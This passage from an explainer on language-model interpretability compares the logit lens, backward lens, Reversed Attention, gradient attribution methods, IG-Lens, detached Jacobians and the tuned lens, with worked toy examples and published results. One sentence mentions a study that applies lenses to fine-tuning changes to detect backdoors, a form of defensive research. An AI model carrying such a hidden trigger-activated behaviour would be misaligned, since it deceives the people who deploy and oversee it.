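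They compared the method with three published editing methods on 1,000 CounterFact samples, editing one fact at a time in GPT2-xl. MEND trains an auxiliary network to transform gradients into edits, ROME makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. In the table, efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer, and paraphrase is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Specificity is accuracy on related prompts that the edit should leave alone. The unedited model scores only 11.2 on specificity, so an ideal edit would stay near 11.

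| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 |
| Forward pass shifting, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |

Forward pass shifting matches ROME on the edited prompt, but does much worse on paraphrases and loses almost half of the model's accuracy on related prompts. Katz and colleagues suggest that similar prompts activate some of the same neurons, so the model gives the new answer to those prompts too. The scores may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layer and step size that did best on this benchmark. They present the method as a case study and don't recommend it over existing editors.

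The one-pass method gives nearly the same results as ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer, with almost perfect efficacy, moderate generalisation and poor specificity. We would expect this if writing the target's embedding into FF2 reproduces most of what fine-tuning does there. But on a sample of Wikipedia text, the one-pass method raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only from 93.6 to 93.7, while fine-tuning raised it to 103.4.

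These results are good evidence for the shift because they come from an intervention on the weights. They don't show that GPT2-xl kept the original fact in layer 35, or that it used the neurons in question to produce its original answer, since an edit can override an answer without changing the mechanism that produced it. Katz and colleagues also warn that their results may blur the difference between editing knowledge and merely shifting the output.

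### How much of the readout the analyst supplied

The gradient at the final state depends on the model's output probabilities, the unembedding vectors, the target and the final normalisation. The analyst can see the probabilities without a lens, and reading this gradient as tokens partly returns the target the analyst chose.

In the toy model, the forward pass is the same in every row of the table, so the model always predicts Paris.

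| Where | Target | Paris | Rome | the | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Rome | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.01 | Rome |
| Final state | Paris | −0.28 | 0.26 | 0.01 | Paris |
| Earlier state | Rome | −0.74 | 0.72 | 0.01 | Paris |
| Earlier state | Paris | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.01 | Rome |

In the first two rows, the lowest token is the target the analyst chose. So finding "Paris" in the upper layers after choosing it as the target is not evidence that the model associated Messi with Paris.

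The gradient at lower layers still partly reflects the target by construction, because a copy of the gradient from the top reaches them unchanged. With Rome as the target, the copy that reaches the toy model's earlier state is (0.72, −0.74). The last layer adds (−1.46, 1.46), which outweighs the copy and brings the total to (−0.74, 0.72). Paris is then lowest, even though the target is Rome.

The gradient is still correct. Adding a little of Paris's unembedding vector to the earlier state makes Rome more likely, because the last layer swaps the two entries. The mistake is to read the list as though a token's vector meant the same thing before and after the swap. In the real models, the target stayed near the bottom in most layers, which the top-layer formula alone could not have predicted. This suggests that the later layers mostly didn't scramble the signal in this way.

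Related words such as "Macron" and "France" may appear because the network connects them with the prompt, or only because their unembedding vectors resemble that of "Paris". In the second case, they would get low scores for any prompt whose target is "Paris". A simple control would be to project the target's unembedding vector by itself, with the sign reversed, and see which other tokens get low scores.

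The list is also less detailed than it looks. GPT2-xl's vocabulary is about 30 times larger than the width of its residual stream, so most of the information in the slopes at the logits cannot reach the final state. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, estimate that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost at this step in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the negative coefficient of the observed next token kept its sign. The next 5 to 10 coefficients were much weaker but still correlated with the originals, while a larger share of the norm went to the long tail of other tokens as noise. They measured a mathematical projection rather than a lens readout, but the same restriction applies to both. We would therefore trust the tokens at the two ends of a backward readout more than those in between.

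Godey and Artzi also argue that this compression makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts their measurement but disputes that the compression is harmful, based on experiments with very small models. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the final state still trains the unembedding matrix, and removing it from that matrix's update raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Either way, the MLP signals don't show everything that a training step changes.

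Choosing the target is hardest when the aim is to explain an actual prediction. The predicted token is the natural choice, but it gives almost no signal when the model is confident. For example, if the model gave "Barcelona" a probability of 0.99, the target's coefficient is only −0.01. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of how language models choose German articles, used less likely articles as targets because the models were often so confident of the right article that the gradients were close to zero and training on them was unstable. A less likely target gives a stronger signal, but with "Paris" as the target, the gradient describes how the weights would have to change for the model to answer "Paris", which may reveal little about why it answered "Barcelona".

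### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Katz and colleagues say it is unclear whether gradients use the same embedding space in every layer. Gradients in the early layers may need another transformation before the unembedding can decode them into tokens, as others have proposed for the forward pass. Katz and colleagues did not use a learned transformation of this kind because researchers had not agreed on one.

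Very small signals are a separate problem. In GPT2-medium, a vector of zeros gives a readout with punctuation, "the" and "and" at the top and "VIDIA" and "advertisement" near the bottom. This ranking comes from the learned offset in the final normalisation, which is all that remains when the input is zero. Signals close to zero give similar lists, probably because implementations add a small constant before dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps tiny vectors from being fully scaled up.

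Rescaling the signals before projecting them made the target appear in more places. For an edit that changed the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" to "music", that word appeared in many cells that had previously shown unrelated tokens. Rescaling also hides how little these signals change the weights, so any such readout should include the original norms.

Even for larger vectors, the unembedding matrix itself makes some tokens more likely to appear in a readout. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed the matrix without running any prompts and found that its strongest direction is associated with punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and" in GPT-OSS-120B, and with English spellings from before the nineteenth century in Gemma-2-2B. A coherent group of tokens in a readout may therefore reflect the matrix more than the prompt.

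The analysis assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which most developers use, rescale each entry of the gradient separately. The backward signals stay the same, but the update is no longer a simple sum of n outer products, and its rank can change. The derivations also leave out normalisation layers, biases and positional information.

Finally, the account covers a single edit with fixed token embeddings. Fine-tuning usually involves many prompts and steps, and training from scratch also changes the embeddings. The combined effect of many updates can look quite different from any one of them. For example, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a term that averages over the training data to give the probability that one token occurs earlier in the text when another comes next. A trained weight may depend more on statistics like these than on any target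 an analyst could identify.

Katz and colleagues argue that, at least in the later layers, training writes token embeddings directly into the weights, so it makes sense to read those layers in terms of tokens. This is their reply to critics who say that the logit lens only correlates with a model's behaviour. We find the argument persuasive as a claim about updates, because it follows from the form of the gradient and the editing experiment supports it. It also helps explain why the logit lens works in late layers, since training pushes their outputs towards the embeddings of the correct tokens. But it doesn't establish that a particular token in a readout contributed to the prediction, which would still take an intervention.

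### Reversed Attention and later work

The original paper leaves out attention layers. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) covers them with a method that doesn't need the unembedding for its readout. The paper shows that, for each attention head, the backward pass computes a matrix with the same shape as the head's attention weights, with one entry for each pair of positions. Each entry is, up to a constant, the derivative of the loss with respect to one attention score before the softmax. If an entry is negative, a training step moves the query at one position and the key at the other closer together, which strengthens that connection.

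These grids are much sparser than ordinary attention maps. In one head of GPT2-small, with the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and "tomato" as the target, the main update connects "of" with "tomato". When the target is "cherry", the same head's grid connects "of" with "Cherry". The grid is easy to read, but like the backward lens, it depends on the target. Katz and Wolf note that such a grid shows how training would repurpose a head, which isn't necessarily what the head does now.

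They also tested whether the size of the grid identifies heads that matter for the existing prediction, which Katz and colleagues had not done for MLP signals. They switched off every attention head, switched them back on in order of importance, and measured how quickly accuracy recovered over 21 simple tasks. They mainly compared their method with causal mediation, which ranks heads by replacing their outputs one at a time and observing the change. The table gives some of the results for GPT2-xl, where a higher score means a faster recovery. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples.

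| Task | Examples in prompt | Random order | Causal mediation | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Country to capital | 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Country to capital | 5 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Middle item of three | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Middle item of three | 5 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Reversed Attention tends to do better when the model can already perform the task. It also takes much less compute, since it needs one forward and one backward pass per example, while causal mediation needs a forward pass for every head. This comparison is the strongest evidence that quantities from the backward pass can help explain a prediction, but it is about which heads matter, and it relies on the size of the gradients, not on any list of tokens. Katz and Wolf did not compare their ranking with other gradient-based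 methods, which they acknowledge might do as well or better.

In a second experiment, they averaged the grids over training examples, scaled them, and added them to the model's attention on new prompts, without changing any weights. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT2-xl's accuracy on antonyms rose from 0.18 to 0.56. Adding averaged forward attention maps instead raised it to 0.43, so gradients were unnecessary for much of the improvement. The method requires all prompts to have the same length and format.

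More recent work has mostly used gradients or lenses for other purposes. *ERASE* (Waizman, Katz and Wolf, 2026) limits gradients to meaningful token positions so that a model can forget selected facts with less damage to its other abilities. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, by applying lenses to the changes that build up over a whole fine-tuning run rather than to single edits.

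## Gradient attribution, and how the two lenses differ from it

Gradient attribution methods use the same backward pass as the backward lens, but instead of words, they produce scores for prompt tokens or internal states. The analyst first picks an output to explain, such as the logit of "trumpet". These methods are older than either lens, and researchers have studied their weaknesses for longer.

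### From slopes to scores

The simplest method, saliency, uses the gradient itself as the score. Each prompt token enters the model as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, and analysts often use that gradient's length. Saliency measures sensitivity, which can differ greatly from contribution. If y = 5a + 0.1b, with a = 0 and b = 100, saliency gives a a score of 5 and b a score of 0.1, although b contributes all of y's value of 10.

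Gradient times input multiplies each slope by its input, which gives 0 for a and 10 for b. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to how practitioners debug linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. We can compute the same product for a hidden state, and we will call it gradient times activation.

Both methods fail when a function flattens out, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input:

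f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. A language model's probabilities saturate in a similar way when one token's probability is close to 1. The slope of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This is one reason to explain logits rather than probabilities.

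Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by looking at more than one point. The analyst chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the input, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The score for entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

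In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

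Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that each such uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths can give a different answer. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

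Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends a score backward instead of a slope. Starting from the output, it divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. The basic rule gives them 3 and −1. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes other rules, which treat positive and negative contributions separately and weight them by α and β. With α = 2 and β = 1 the inputs receive 4 and −2, and with α = 1 and β = 0 they receive 2 and 0. The total is 2 each time, so we cannot use it to choose between the rules.

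Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a serious defect in a method meant to explain how outputs depend on inputs. We find it less serious when the aim is to explain the computation, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

Attribution patching is a shortcut for activation patching. Copying states from one run into another separately for thousands of components takes thousands of forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each copy from a single gradient:

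estimated change = (replacement state − current state) · gradient

In the toy model, the gradient of the Paris logit at h = (1, 2) is (0, 1). Replacing h with (3, 1) changes h by (2, −1), so the estimated change in the logit is −1, which matches its actual fall from 2 to 1. The estimate is exact because the toy layer is linear. In a nonlinear model, saturation can make it wrong. In the ReLU example, the estimated effect of replacing x = 2 with x = 0 is zero, but the output falls by 1. Gradient times activation is the same estimate for replacing the state with zeros, with the sign flipped.

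### Why Paris rather than Rome?

All these methods need a target, and the predicted token's logit is not always the best one. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of what raises the logit for "Paris" may not make that token more probable. A contrastive target avoids this by using the difference between two logits.

For Paris alone, gradient times activation gives the two entries of h the scores 0 and 2, so the first entry seems irrelevant. For Paris minus Rome, the scores are −1 and 2, so the first entry supports Rome, but the second supports Paris more strongly. These two scores sum to 1, the difference between the two logits.

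The loss behind the backward lens already contains contrasts of this kind. Because the coefficients in its gradient add up to zero, we can rewrite the gradient at the final state as

sum over all other tokens k of p(k) · (u(k) − u(target))

Each term compares another token with the target, weighted by that token's probability. If the model puts nearly all its probability on Paris and the target is Rome, the backward lens therefore addresses roughly the question "why Paris rather than Rome?", but its output is tokens instead of scores for parts of the state.

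### One formula for the three methods

Leaving out normalisation, the final logit of token t is the dot product of its unembedding vector uₜ with the final state. Let J be the Jacobian from the intermediate state h to the final state for one prompt. If h changes by a small vector d, the final state changes by about J d, and the logit by about uₜ · J d. Gradient times activation is the same expression with h in place of d:

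gradient times activation: uₜ · J h

If J is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector as it is, this becomes uₜ · h, the logit lens score. Using the logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that the later layers pass changes through untouched.

For the backward lens, let g be the gradient of the loss at the final state. The backward pass multiplies g by the transpose of J, which swaps the matrix's rows and columns, and the lens projects the result:

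backward lens: uₜ · Jᵀ g

This product does not contain the activation h directly, although J and g both depend on it. To turn the backward signal into an attribution, we must take its dot product with h. With Rome as the target, the signal in the toy model is (−0.74, 0.72), and its dot product with (1, 2) is about 0.71. This number is the gradient-times-activation score of the whole state for the loss, and it contains no tokens.

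The table applies all three formulas to the toy model, again with Rome as the target for the backward lens.

| Token | Logit lens | Gradient times activation | Actual logit | Backward lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.74 |
| Rome | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| the | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0.01 |

Gradient times activation matches the output because J includes the swap in the last layer. The logit lens uses the identity matrix in place of J, so it misses the swap and does not match the output. Gradient times activation matches exactly only because the toy layer is linear and adds no constant. In a real model, J h can be far from the final state.

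Computing J h once gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so gradient attribution can also produce a ranked list. The Jacobian lens averages J over many prompts before applying it.

Normalisation complicates the formula. The earlier example divides the final state (3, 4) by its length and gives a logit of 0.6 for the unembedding vector (1, 0). The logit's gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying by the state gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is zero for every token and every state, because scaling the state up or down leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the logit has no slope along the state's direction. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0) and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the logit. Standard layer normalisation behaves the same way, apart from its learned offset and the small constant in its denominator. An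 analyst who wants the scores at the final state to add up to the logit must therefore freeze the normalisation, as in direct logit attribution.

### What each method can answer

The table summarises the differences. The backward lens column refers to the signals for the second MLP matrix.

| | Logit lens | Backward lens | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | An intermediate state | The backward signal at a layer's output | A gradient, usually combined with an input or state |
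| What comes out | A ranked list of tokens | A ranked list of tokens | A score for each input or internal component |
| Needs a target? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Includes later layers? | No | Yes, through their slopes | Yes, through their slopes |
| Question it answers | What would the model output if the later layers were deleted? | Which token vectors, added here, would raise or lower the loss fastest? | Which inputs or components does this output depend on? |

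Which of these methods is best depends on the question. Gradient times activation matched the toy model's output better than the logit lens did. But an engineer who wants to stop the computation early needs to know what the model would output at that point, and the logit lens shows exactly that, while gradient times activation does not. Neither method shows what a training step will write into an MLP.

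The methods can be ranked once they are used for the same task. For example, we could use each one to choose the layer whose removal would most reduce the probability of "trumpet". We would choose the layer with the largest jump in the readout for the logit lens, the layer with the largest backward signal for the backward lens, and the layer with the highest score for gradient attribution. We would then remove each chosen layer and compare how much the probability falls. The choice of task can determine which method does best. For instance, a test that removes components favors a method that estimates the effect of removing them. The task should therefore depend on what the user needs to know.

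### IG-Lens: dividing a probability among layers

Direct logit attribution divides a logit into parts that add up to it, but because the softmax is not linear, those parts do not add up to a probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies integrated gradients to this problem.

The method follows one token position through the model. It draws a path from a baseline, the average hidden state over the sequence, through the position's states at chosen layers to its final state. At each point on the path, it uses the logit lens to compute the target token's probability. Each chosen layer's score is the integral over the stretch of the path that ends at that layer.

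The integral of a gradient along a path equals the change in the function between the path's two ends. Each layer's score is therefore the target's logit lens probability at that layer minus its probability at the previous chosen layer. Nguyen's default version computes these differences directly, without gradients. The scores add up exactly to the total change because the intermediate values cancel. In the toy model, the logit lens gives Paris a probability of 0.27 at the intermediate state and 0.73 at the end, so the last layer's score is 0.46.

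IG-Lens provides less than its name suggests, because it leaves out a layer's effect on the layers above it and, like the logit lens, can't detect information that the unembedding cannot yet read. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation as the tradeoff for an exact sum, and recommends other methods for measuring a layer's total effect.

The results so far are mostly numerical checks. On Llama-3.2-1B, the scores add up to the change in probability almost to the limits of the computer's precision, whether the program divides each stretch into 4 steps or 64. The two must be equal, so the match confirms that the code is correct. The paper also gives one example, in which the question is "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and the answer is "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For "capital" in the answer, layer 12 receives 0.96 of the probability. The model splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi", and most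 of their probability appears in later layers, with 0.70 at layer 15 for "H" and 0.59 at layer 16 for "anoi".

Layer 12 was the first chosen layer in this example, so its score covers everything up to that point. The score would be the same whether the model arrived at "capital" in layer 5 or in layer 12. Layer 14 has a score of −0.08 for "capital" because the readout became slightly less confident there, but comparing neighbouring logit lens readouts would show the same drop.

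Nguyen proposes removing the layer where IG-Lens places a token's onset and checking whether the token's probability falls more than when other layers are removed. This is a good test, but the paper only plans it. Until someone runs it, we see IG-Lens as a tidy way to present logit lens probabilities, with no evidence that its scores identify the layers that matter for the prediction.

### An exact linear map for one prompt

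If the later layers were linear, gradient times activation would reproduce the final state. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) shows how far real models are from this, and how changing the gradient makes the reconstruction exact.

Many operations in a transformer multiply their input x by a factor A(x) that depends on x. One example is the activation function Swish, which computes x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At x = 1, Swish outputs 0.73 but its derivative is 0.93, so multiplying the derivative by x does not give the output. If we instead treat the sigmoid as a constant, fixed at its current value of 0.73, the derivative is 0.73, and multiplying it by x gives the output exactly.

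Golden does this throughout the model, freezing the scale in each normalisation layer, the nonlinear part of each activation function and all the attention weights. The resulting detached Jacobian has one matrix for each prompt token. Multiplying each token's input vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision. Golden shows this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output, even approximately. Computing the detached Jacobian takes about 10 seconds for an 8-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B.

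The detached Jacobian reproduces the output but cannot predict how the output will change when the input does. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, Swish rises by 0.094. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.093, and the frozen one only 0.073. Golden states that the matrices hold for a single input and that even a nearby input needs new ones. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, which could give the impression, avoided by the published title, that the map also works for inputs near the prompt.

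Exact reconstruction also doesn't determine which token deserves the credit. Suppose a network multiplies 2 by 3, and each number comes from a different prompt token. If we freeze the 2, the token that supplied the 3 gets credit for the whole output of 6, and if we freeze the 3, the other token does. Both attributions reconstruct the output exactly. Golden's method freezes the attention weights and gives credit only for the content that attention carries. A token that mattered because it directed attention towards "Davis", for instance, would get no credit for that.

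Golden then reads the detached Jacobian as tokens, which makes it another kind of lens. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the matrix amplifies them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decode to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". The strongest input directions decode to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. A few directions account for most of the Jacobian.

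The earlier version of the paper also covers individual layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continues the same prompt with "Golden", the early layers decode to nonsense, and later ones decode first to general words about bridges and then to places around San Francisco. In a small pilot, Golden used the matrices to steer models towards mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Qwen 3 8B, given "Here is a painting of the", continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Because this is an intervention, it shows that the matrices can affect the output, but three examples from three models are too few to show how reliably they do so.

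### Contrastive attribution on realistic failures

Most of the evidence so far comes from toy functions and short prompts. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient-based attribution to mistakes that models make on ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks covered instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and tasks for AI agents (GAIA2), whose inputs averaged over 12,000 tokens. The mistakes came mainly from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, and from the 4-billion-parameter model for the agent tasks.

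For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model toward a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input tokens. They used AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers that runs a single backward pass with modified gradient rules and then multiplies the result by the activations. When the input scores did not explain the failure, they also built graphs that trace relevance from layer to layer.

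Many failures were excluded before this stage, mostly because no single replacement token would have repaired the answer. Usable pairs of tokens existed for 41% of the MATH failures and 17% to 21% of the failures on the other three benchmarks. The results therefore apply to mistakes that replacing one token could repair. The sample may also be smaller than these percentages suggest. They imply about 145 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, but the total given in an appendix is 57.

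Tan and colleagues judged that the input scores alone were enough to identify the problem in most cases outside MATH. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. It clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest one.

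We are less sure how much this adds. A reader of the output already knows that the instruction failed to prevent the comma, and "the model gave too little weight to the instruction" nearly repeats that. The scores are more useful when they show something unexpected. In one programming task, the model wrongly continued a line of code with "(a", and the scores showed a strong influence from an irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt.

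The categories also depended on judgement. Two annotators judged whether the scores explained each failure. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

In MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graphs. One model had written 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4 and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Scores for prompt tokens can't show how the model computed the power. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding this out would require tracing individual neurons.

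Tan and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 60 failures. They masked input tokens in order of attribution score until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another version of LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

A shared task like this one allows methods to be ranked, and here LRP ranks above saliency. The comparison leaves out integrated gradients, gradient times input and the simple method of masking each token in turn. Changing the top token is also easier than getting the right answer, since the model could switch from one wrong answer to another.

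The study also ran larger models on the cases the smallest one got wrong. As size increased, the scores for the instruction, the rest of the request and the partial answer all moved towards the correct token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift is unavoidable. The scores approximately divide up the difference between two logits, so when a larger model prefers the correct token, the scores must on the whole favour it too. The change in the instruction's share is better evidence, because the larger models could have corrected the mistake without relying more on the instruction.

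### The case against gradient attribution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps for image classifiers by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output, and recomputing the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change. Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, produced maps that still looked much like the originals. Such a map can show a bird's outline because that outline is in the picture, whatever the network has learned about birds.

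The same suspicion applies to methods that multiply by the input, because the input stays the same when the weights change. The problem matters more now that attributions have practical uses. *Playing the Network Backward* lists several, such as correcting vision models that rely on spurious cues and finding the components responsible for a behaviour.

The paper also offers a partial reply. It describes attribution as a distribution over paths running backward through the network, and the heatmap summarizes where those paths end. When the weights were randomized, the distributions for vision models changed clearly, even in cases where the heatmaps stayed similar. So the backward calculation can depend on the learned weights even when the heatmap, which is all that most users see, hardly does.

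The logit lens would fail part of this test by construction. A readout at layer 20 uses nothing from layer 21 onwards, so randomising those layers can't change it, even though the model's output would become nonsense. We would also like to see the backward lens applied to a randomised model, since the target ranks low partly because of the form of the gradient. If the target still appeared at the bottom of the list in most layers of an untrained model, we would learn little from that pattern about what training had done.

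*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. The paper proves that if the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near an input.

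Functions of one variable show why. Each function in the table is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so by completeness the score of x is always 1.

| Function | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | None |
| x / 2 | 1 | The output rises |
| 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | The output falls |

Integrated gradients addresses saturation by averaging the gradient along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The resulting score doesn't isolate the gradient at the input itself, so someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising x would increase the output, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

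The theorems do not rule out every use of gradient attribution. They don't cover the plain gradient, which fails completeness but correctly gives the slope in each row of the table. They also don't cover AttnLRP, because it does not preserve the total exactly. And they prove only that a method can fail on some models in a rich class, not how often it fails on trained language models. In the masking experiment, masking an average of fewer than two tokens was enough to change the top prediction, but without a random ordering for comparison we can't tell how good that result is.

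Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably altered inputs. This is often practical for a short prompt, but much less so for a model with thousands of components and prompts of 12,000 tokens. In that case, attribution patching can produce a shortlist of components to test with real interventions. A saturated component may score near zero and be left off the shortlist, so testing some low-scoring components as well can help catch such cases.

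## When layers encode things differently: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens works only if earlier layers store information in the directions that the unembedding reads. In the toy model they don't, so the lens shows Rome when the state supports Paris. In a real model, an intermediate state can also hold the right information while the lens shows a wrong token or nonsense.

The usual fix is to apply a matrix to the state before the unembedding. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens choose this matrix differently, so their readouts have different meanings.

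### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens on several model families and found that its quality varied widely. It was already known to work poorly on GPT-Neo models. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried to improve their readouts by including the last transformer layer in the lens, which only partly worked. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, even this version showed nothing interpretable before layer 21.

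In BLOOM and in OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. A reader could easily mistake this token for the model's guess about the next one, which is what the logit lens shows in some other models.

The readouts are also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a large amount of text, and compared it with the average probability from the model's real output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it were wrong about individual positions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability for a typical token that the model predicts is too low by a factor of about 16. The outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters,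 differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the sequence of readouts as a belief that changes with new evidence. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. But with a biased lens, we know before seeing the prompt that later layers will raise the probabilities of some tokens and lower those of others.

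To look for a cause, they also computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B, recording how the entries of the hidden state vary together across many inputs. Two entries with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers. With those two removed, the matrices gradually become less similar as the distance between layers grows. In many models, the last layer also differs sharply from the ones before it.

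This drift suggests that concepts change direction between layers, but it doesn't prove that any particular concept does, because a layer that only adds new information also changes the covariance. It would be stronger evidence if a change of coordinates repaired the readout.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a trained matrix A and a trained constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(norm(A h + b) · U)

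The vector b can supply whatever the later layers add to every input, which the logit lens leaves out. The matrix A can rotate, stretch or mix the entries of the state. In the toy model, training could find the matrix that swaps the two entries, and the lens would then predict Paris from the state (1, 2), as the model does.

Belrose and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output for the same text. They use the model's output as the target instead of the actual next token, because a map trained on actual next tokens might learn to predict those tokens better than the model does. Each map starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 66 million tokens in total.

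The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on every model tested, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters. Its perplexity was much lower at all depths, and it was much less biased. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). This supports the view that neighbouring layers use similar formats and distant ones do not. The maps also transferred to fine-tuned models. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna.

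A trained map could achieve all this by using patterns that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, then removed them from the model's hidden states. This also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, so the lens does rely on information that the model also uses.

### How a lens can skip ahead

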